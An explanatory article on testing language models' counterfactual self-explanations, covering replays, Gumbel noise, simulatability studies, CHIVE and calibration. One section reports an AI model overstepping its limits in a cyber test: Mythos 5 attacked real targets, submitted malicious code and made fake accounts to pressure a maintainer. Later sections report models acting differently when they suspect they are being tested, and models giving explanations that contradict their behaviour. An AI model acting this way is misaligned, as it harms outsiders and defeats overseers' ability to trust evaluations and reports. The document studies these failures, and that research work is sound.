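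Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article does not mention counterfactuals or probabilities.

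Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the current consolidated text.

A lender could therefore tell an applicant, without giving a probability, that its model would have approved her if her income had been €45,000. If it also tells her that earning €45,000 will get her a loan next year, it is making a prediction about her and its future model, and it should say how confident it is.

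## Testing a model's claims about what it would have done

Suppose a lender claims that its model would have approved an applicant if their income had been €45,000. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, running it once on the changed application can check the claim. Large language models' outputs usually vary, so the same model may approve the changed application in one run and reject it in the next. If the model's explanation gives an 80% probability that it would have approved the application, a tester needs something to compare the 80% with, even though nobody ever submitted that application.

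The best substitute for observing what a model would have done is a replay, which means running the system again with one thing changed. This works well for software because a tester can restore the same instructions, documents and conversation, but the delivery robot's manager can't bring back the crowd from that morning.

Testers can ask two questions about a replay, and it is easy to mistake one for the other:

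- How often does the model act differently under the change? The answer is a rate over many fresh runs.
- Would this particular run have gone differently? The answer is a claim about a single case.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used replays to study a mistake by Google's language model Gemma-3-27B. A script contained a function called randomNum with two parameters, max and min. The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. The names clearly caused most of the errors, which answers the first question.

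For a single run in which the model made the mistake, the probability that the new names would have prevented it is a probability of necessity, so the two error rates put limits on it. The researchers chose the names in every run, which simplifies the formulas given earlier. If we treat the observed rates as exact, the lower limit is the drop in the error rate divided by the original rate, (26 − 1)/26, or 0.96, and the upper limit is 1.

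Most edits have smaller effects. If an edit lowers an error rate from 60% to 40%, the probability that it would have prevented a given error could be anywhere from 0.33 (0.2/0.6) to 1. More replays would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

### Reusing the random numbers

To go further with a single run, we need to know where its variation comes from. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it repeats four steps:

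1. The model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. A formula turns the scores into probabilities.
3. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities.
4. The program adds that token to the text and starts again.

Only the third step involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the output is nearly fixed and one replay is enough to answer both questions. At higher temperatures, the sampler uses numbers that look random but are computed from a starting value, or seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers.

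It might seem that one could settle the single case by changing the prompt and reusing the seed. Suppose a language model chooses the delivery robot's route, and each route is a single token. The probabilities below come from an example in Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, with routes added:

| Token | Actual prompt | Prompt that says the lift is broken |
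|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.4 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stairs | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model chose the lift. How likely is it that the model would have chosen the stairs if the prompt had said the lift was broken?

A common sampler lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where the random number falls. If the order is lift, corridor, stairs, the number must have been below 0.4. Under the altered prompt, every number below 0.4 falls on the corridor, so the probability of the stairs is 0. If the order is corridor, stairs, lift, the number must have been at least 0.6. Under the altered prompt, every such number falls on the stairs, so the probability is 1.

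The order of the tokens is arbitrary, and nobody who asks about the stairs is thinking of it. Beckers objects to relying on seeds for a similar reason. If the seed comes from the clock, the answer can depend on whether the program ran on Tuesday or Wednesday.

### Fixed noise and fresh noise

The Gumbel-max construction avoids the problem of order by giving each token its own random number. The sampler draws these numbers from a Gumbel distribution, adds each to the logarithm of its token's probability, and picks the token with the largest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) use this construction to generate counterfactual text. The method stores the random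 numbers from the actual run, changes the input, and adds the same numbers to the new log probabilities.

With made-up noise values, the choice of route might look like this:

| Token | Noise | Actual score | Actual total | Altered score | Altered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1.00 | −0.92 | **0.08** | −∞ | −∞ |
| Corridor | 0.90 | −1.20 | −0.30 | −0.92 | −0.02 |
| Stairs | 0.60 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.51 | **0.09** |

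With this noise, the model would have chosen the stairs. If nobody stored the noise, we have to infer it from the model's choice of the lift. This inference is the abduction step in causal modelling. The calculation is easier if we replace each token's noise g with E = e^(−g), which follows the standard exponential distribution. The model then chooses the token with the smallest E/p, where p is the token's probability.

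1. Let t be the lift's value of E/p. Since the lift won, E was greater than 0.3t for both the corridor and the stairs.
2. An exponential quantity that has passed some point behaves beyond it as if it were starting afresh. So E is 0.3t + a for the corridor and 0.3t + b for the stairs, where a and b are new exponential draws.
3. Under the altered prompt, the corridor wins if (0.3t + a)/0.4 is less than (0.3t + b)/0.6. This simplifies to b > 0.15t + 1.5a.
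4. The winning value t is also a standard exponential, so the probability of this is 1/1.15 × 1/2.5, or 0.35.

The stairs therefore get 0.65. Beckers would instead draw fresh noise, which gives them 0.60, the ordinary probability under the altered prompt.

Fresh noise follows from his independence rule for complete models. The prompt affects every token that comes after it. If the prompt changes, every draw takes place under new conditions, and the actual output says nothing about how those draws would have come out. Written out, for an actual prompt x with output y and an altered prompt x*,

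P(output would have been y* | x, y, and the prompt had been x*) = P(y* | x*).

On this view, the question about a single case has the same numerical answer as the question about rates. Beckers acknowledges that a computer's random numbers are not irreducible chance, but he replies that people who describe a language model by its probabilities intend to ignore how the machine generates those numbers.

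Replays can't show which value is right. The table gives the probability of the stairs under the altered prompt after each choice the model might actually have made:

| Actual choice | How often | Fixed Gumbel noise | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Corridor | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Stairs | 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both columns average to 0.60, so a tester who runs the altered prompt a thousand times should see the stairs about 600 times under either column. This is the same dispute as the one over the two lifts and the hidden coin.

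The 1 in the table illustrates a property called counterfactual stability. Under fixed Gumbel noise, another output can replace the actual one only if the change multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the actual output's. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and an edit to the prompt doesn't change these probabilities. If the model picked 1 under the original prompt, it must also pick 1 under the edited prompt when the noise is fixed. With fresh noise, it would do so with a probability of one in a thousand.

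However, stability does not explain the 0.65. The lift has zero probability under the altered prompt, so stability allows both the corridor and the stairs and does not change their probabilities. Beckers concludes that the Gumbel-max model also raises the probability of the stairs, an increase that nothing in the actual choice supports. He shows that one can impose stability directly, without storing any noise, by excluding the outputs it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

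The choice between the two methods should depend on the purpose. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses stored noise to generate altered versions of student writing, a task in which the random part of the text should stay fixed. An explainer usually wants to find changes that would have produced a different output, and Beckers points out that a bias towards the original output makes these harder to find. Fresh noise also works with any model that a tester can query, while the Gumbel method requires control of the sampler. Replays in the rest of this section use fresh noise. If the change comes partway through a run, everything before it stays the same and only the later tokens are redrawn.

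### Predicting a model from its explanation

A replay can check a counterfactual that a model states outright, but many self-explanations (models' own accounts of why they gave an output) only name a reason, such as a patient's age. The reader has to infer what the model would do with another patient. Counterfactual simulatability tests whether readers can do this. A reader predicts the model's answer to an altered input, first without the explanation and then with it, and the tester runs the model on that input to check both predictions.

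In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each question had two possible answers and came from one of seven datasets. In one dataset, the model judges whether a patient has heart disease, and in another, whether an employee is about to leave a company. Each altered input was another case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. The test used 7,000 pairs of original and altered inputs, and five smaller language models acted as readers.

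They measured the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If readers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

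A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five readers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

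The explanation implies that the car would also have continued straight after the swap, but the replay contradicts this. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Still, concealed bias does not seem to be the main cause of misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. Models apparently have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

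Mayne and colleagues ran each model only once on each input, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a model gives one answer in 60% of runs and another in 40%, a reader who predicts the more common answer will be wrong 40% of the time, even with a perfect explanation. A single answer that contradicts the explanation may also be due to chance. Running the altered input many times would help show whether the explanation misdescribes the model or the model has no settled answer.

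The test also depends on which inputs are altered. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a model's reasoning is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which there was no reason to include in the explanation. Changing one feature at a time avoids this problem but misses effects that appear only when two features change together. It can also produce impossible cases, such as patients with medically inconsistent features.

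Language models may also read explanations differently from people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sets up a similar two-phase test for both people and language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two phases to compare free-form reasons with statements about which parts of the input mattered.

### When the model proposes the change

A more direct test is to ask the model to edit the input so that its own answer would change, and then run the model on the edited input. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar introduced a test of self-generated counterfactuals in 2025, and Beckers reports that they found language models did rather poorly.

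He adds that their method is sound only when the model always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a lender's language model approves a particular application in 40% of runs. In one run it rejects the applicant, then says that it would have approved her with a higher income. A tester raises the income on the form, runs the model once, and gets an approval. The original form also had a 40% chance of approval in that run. If many runs show that the higher income raises the approval rate only from 40% to 45%, the model's claim has failed, even though the single run seemed to confirm it.

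### Finding out what moved the answer

The study of the randomNum mistake came from CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues' system for doing this kind of checking automatically. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real conversations, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating program then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

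Some of the causes it finds would be hard to guess. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit rather than taking the written explanations as true, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

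These measurements were used to build a test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. An item counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each item was true.

They then gave the predictor three kinds of tool that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of them improved its predictions. One tool explicitly named the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the true items. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but their output didn't show whether one caused the other, so the predictor had to guess. Explainers can't yet use these tools in place of replays.

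Training was more successful. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own past exchanges, asked whether a certain edit would have changed their behaviour, and trained them on the measured answers. The models improved substantially on investigations they had not seen, including some with prompts from a different source.

They also improved on a standard test they weren't trained for. Each prompt contains a planted hint, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model has to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Gains on this test may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier training method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

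Training models to write explanations in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results. This matters because an explanation can reveal a cause the user had not thought of, while a yes-or-no prediction covers only the edit she asks about. The improvement in prediction does not show that the models observe their own workings, since they may instead have learned which kinds of edit tend to matter.

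The test also leaves out every edit that moved the rate by between 15 and 50 points, which limits its use for an explainer that has to state probabilities. A model could score well on the clear cases and still give a probability of 30% where 60% is correct.

### A replay after a security incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a language model from Anthropic. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but it had access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project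 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

The model had incorrectly stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, so it might not have attacked if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with replays. On long tasks, a program periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers made such a summary when the model was about to submit the code, then made up to 16 edits to it. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

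They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

The edits did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits, the model attacked in every sample. With more than about four, when asked, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

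### A checking routine

Before editing a case, a tester should replay it unchanged. If a model turned down an application once but approves it in most unchanged replays, the refusal was an unusual result, and the edit need not be the reason for a later approval. If the unchanged replays hardly ever reproduce the original result, they may also lack something that affected the original run.

More runs let the tester check more precise claims. With 30 runs, an estimate near 0.66 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish "about two in three" from "about even". Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 345 runs.

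Calibration compares stated values with what happens. The tester collects many claims, groups those with similar values, and replays the altered cases. For a language model that explains loan decisions, the results might be:

| Stated probability of approval | Number of claims | Average approval rate in replays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.65 |

This model's low and middle probabilities are about right, but an applicant who hears "90%" should treat it as 65%. The test should use claims like those applicants will hear, including the middling cases that CHIVE leaves out.

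A model's probabilities can be well calibrated and still give users very little information. Suppose half of the possible changes to an application lead to approval in 55% of runs and the other half in 5%. A model that always gives a probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated. The tester can detect this problem by squaring the difference between each stated probability and the result of a replay (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), then averaging the squares. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 30% scores 0.21 on average, while one that correctly assigns 55% and 5% scores about 0.15.

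A tester can check coherence without replays by asking, in separate conversations, for the probability that the model would have approved the changed application and the probability that it would not have. The two should add up to 1. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of approval an applicant is given depends on which question she asks. Dividing both by their total gives 0.58 and 0.42, which add up to 1, but only replays can show whether they are accurate. The check does not suit Lewis's account, under which both values for the untossed coin are 0.

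Values should also stay the same when only the wording changes. The tester can ask about "an income of €45,000" and "earnings of €45,000 a year", and expect the same value. "A higher income" is a different antecedent, so its value may differ. Testers also need to try several wordings of each edit in the replays. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. If an outcome shifts that easily, a tester who tries only one version of an edit may credit the edit with an effect that any rewording would have had.

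Results can depend just as much on what the model is asked. In the AISI study, six models showed a gap between what they did and what they said about harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them.

Finally, the tester should look for signs that the model treats the replay as a test, since this can distort the results. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would not do if it believed the situation was real, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. Järviniemi and colleagues found both kinds of suspicion in another set of 100 simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left this model out of their analysis of the July incident for a similar reason.

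In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models mentioned that their conduct might be being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned it in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

A tester can count the remarks in the model's written reasoning that suggest it suspects a test, and ask the model afterwards what it thought the task was for. Both are necessary because the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the task's purpose, it identified the task as a test of its conduct 45% of the time. If the suspicion is common, the tester should report its rate next to the value from the replays, and make the replays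 more realistic before relying on them.
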